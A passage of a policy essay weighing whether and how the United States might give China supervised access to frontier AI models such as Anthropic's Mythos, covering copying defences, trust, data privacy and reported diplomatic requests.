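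These programmes are meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get similar models. They show that a company can share a model with chosen users for months, and that those users can produce something valuable to others, as Mozilla did. But Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. Every new partner has employees and suppliers who might let someone else in, and a rival state's ministries and companies would have a great many.

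Neither programme was designed for a rival state, and Glasswing included no Chinese institutions. Anthropic could choose partners that shared its interest in safer software. Mozilla, for instance, makes a browser and has little reason to train a competitor to Claude. A Chinese ministry with the same access might pass the model's answers to an AI laboratory, or tell its own hackers about a flaw instead of repairing it. American agencies might also give flaws to their hackers instead of repairing them, which is part of Beijing's worry.

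According to The Next Web, if the United States limits access to such models, defensive tools reach its allies more slowly, and if it doesn't, offensive abilities reach its adversaries faster. Sharing finished repairs instead of the models avoids some of this problem. Chinese companies make electronics used all over the world, so fixing the flaws in them would make Americans safer too. But an offer to repair only products sold abroad would not protect the Chinese power grid.

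Excluding a rival also gives it reasons to steal. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US commission on relations with China that the leading models were starting to offer a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. He said China had a further motive for theft because nobody there could try Mythos. A supervised trial of a few days might remove some of that motive by letting Chinese experts judge the model's strength while collecting few answers to train on. It might also alarm them if Mythos turned out to be better than they expected.

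China may adopt similar restrictions. An expert interviewed by ChinaTalk expected that if Chinese models suddenly reached the level of Mythos, Beijing would give them first to government bodies, then to selected companies, and then to the wider public. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials had already discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. American companies build products on Chinese open models, so China could offer continued access to those models in return.

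### How protection damages trust

American agencies have publicly suggested that providers quietly switch suspected copiers to a weaker model, and secretly alter the answers once they have confirmed the copying. Chinese officials can read that advice. Suppose a hospital in Chengdu tests an American model on 200 cases and finds that it recommends the wrong dose in four of them. These may be ordinary errors, or the provider may have mistaken the hospital for a copier and deliberately given it worse answers. The hospital can't tell which, and it has to allow for the possibility that any answer it doesn't check was degraded too.

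A rival could send the same questions from an unconnected account and compare the replies. But identical questions from several accounts are a sign of a copying campaign, so the test might trigger the defence. According to Help Net Security, the agencies also suggest varying the reasoning and style of answers, which would make an honest difference hard to tell from a deliberate one.

The leader could promise never to secretly switch models or alter answers under the agreement, and to refuse requests openly when it suspects copying. It would then lose the advantage of secrecy, because a laboratory that knows which requests failed can rewrite them. The rival would also want proof that the leader was keeping the promise. The agreement could let the rival choose testers, and the provider would tell them about any change to the model. But if those testers warned their country's laboratories, secret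 changes would no longer work as a defence.

Identity checks expose the rival's users to the leader. The provider can notice a laboratory hiding behind a hospital's account only if it knows which hospital holds the account and sees the questions sent from it. A power company's questions over a year could show which software it uses and which faults it can't fix. Wu Xinbo, who directs an American studies centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that China worries about American AI companies collecting customers' data and sharing it with the US government or military, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*.

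An account linked to China's state broadcaster went further and accused Claude of covert surveillance, according to Perfil's *China fija condiciones para negociar sobre IA con EE.UU*. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment. It has a similar fear about China, and refuses Chinese-owned customers partly because Chinese law can compel them to share data with the state.

China could protect its users by having a state office collect their questions, remove the names and pass them on. But transfer stations work in much the same way. The provider would see one enormous customer and could not distinguish a hospital from Moonshot. A compromise would be to give each institution a permanent code and a label such as "hospital" or "steelworks". The provider could then notice a steelworks asking thousands of questions about training AI models, without learning which steelworks it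 was. This would work only if China labelled its institutions honestly.

### What China has asked for

The reported request came in April 2026, at a meeting in Singapore organised by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. Outside the formal sessions, a representative of a Chinese think tank urged Anthropic's staff to give Beijing access to Mythos. La Nación reports that Anthropic refused and that the request alarmed White House security officials. Although it was not an official demand, American officials said the Chinese government had almost certainly approved and directed it. The Chinese embassy's spokesman said he was not familiar with the exchange.

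By August, officials in Beijing were asking why Anthropic denied China access to its models even for normal purposes, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. None of these reports says what China offered in return, or whether it would have accepted limits on how it used the models' answers.

Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July that the two sides should use it to exchange technical practices without trading concessions. They thought access to the latest American models might help Chinese institutions defend their computers, but wanted to keep the subject off the agenda. They agreed with the analyst Paul Triolo that granting such access had become "politically radioactive" in the United States. China Books Review's *Before parity* also advises Washington not to extend cooperation too early, though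 it warns against rushing to exploit a lead that is probably temporary.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said in September that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent's public descriptions of the dialogue cover testing, human control and warnings about serious incidents, but not access to models. The two governments may have discussed access privately.

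### Whether China would accept

Chinese laboratories want American models, since they have gone to great trouble to use them through false accounts. Their government may be less willing to depend on those models officially. In 2026 Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, which would give developing nations an alternative to expensive or proprietary Western systems, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Accepting an American service that Washington could switch off would then be awkward for him.

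Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable in June made such dependence look riskier. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Chinese laboratories, which already sold themselves as cheaper, can now also claim to be more reliable.

A ban on distillation would be another obstacle. China now argues that such bans are an unfair trade practice, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. To accept the providers' usual terms, Beijing would have to agree to a rule it has publicly condemned. It might do so in exchange for something valuable enough, such as help defending its infrastructure, but it would probably insist on a way to check the answers.

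China would probably accept things it could keep more readily than a service it had to trust. It could keep the weights of an older model, for example, or fixes to published software, which anyone can inspect before installing. Washington could not threaten to take these back, so offering them would work better for reassuring China than for holding it to a promise.
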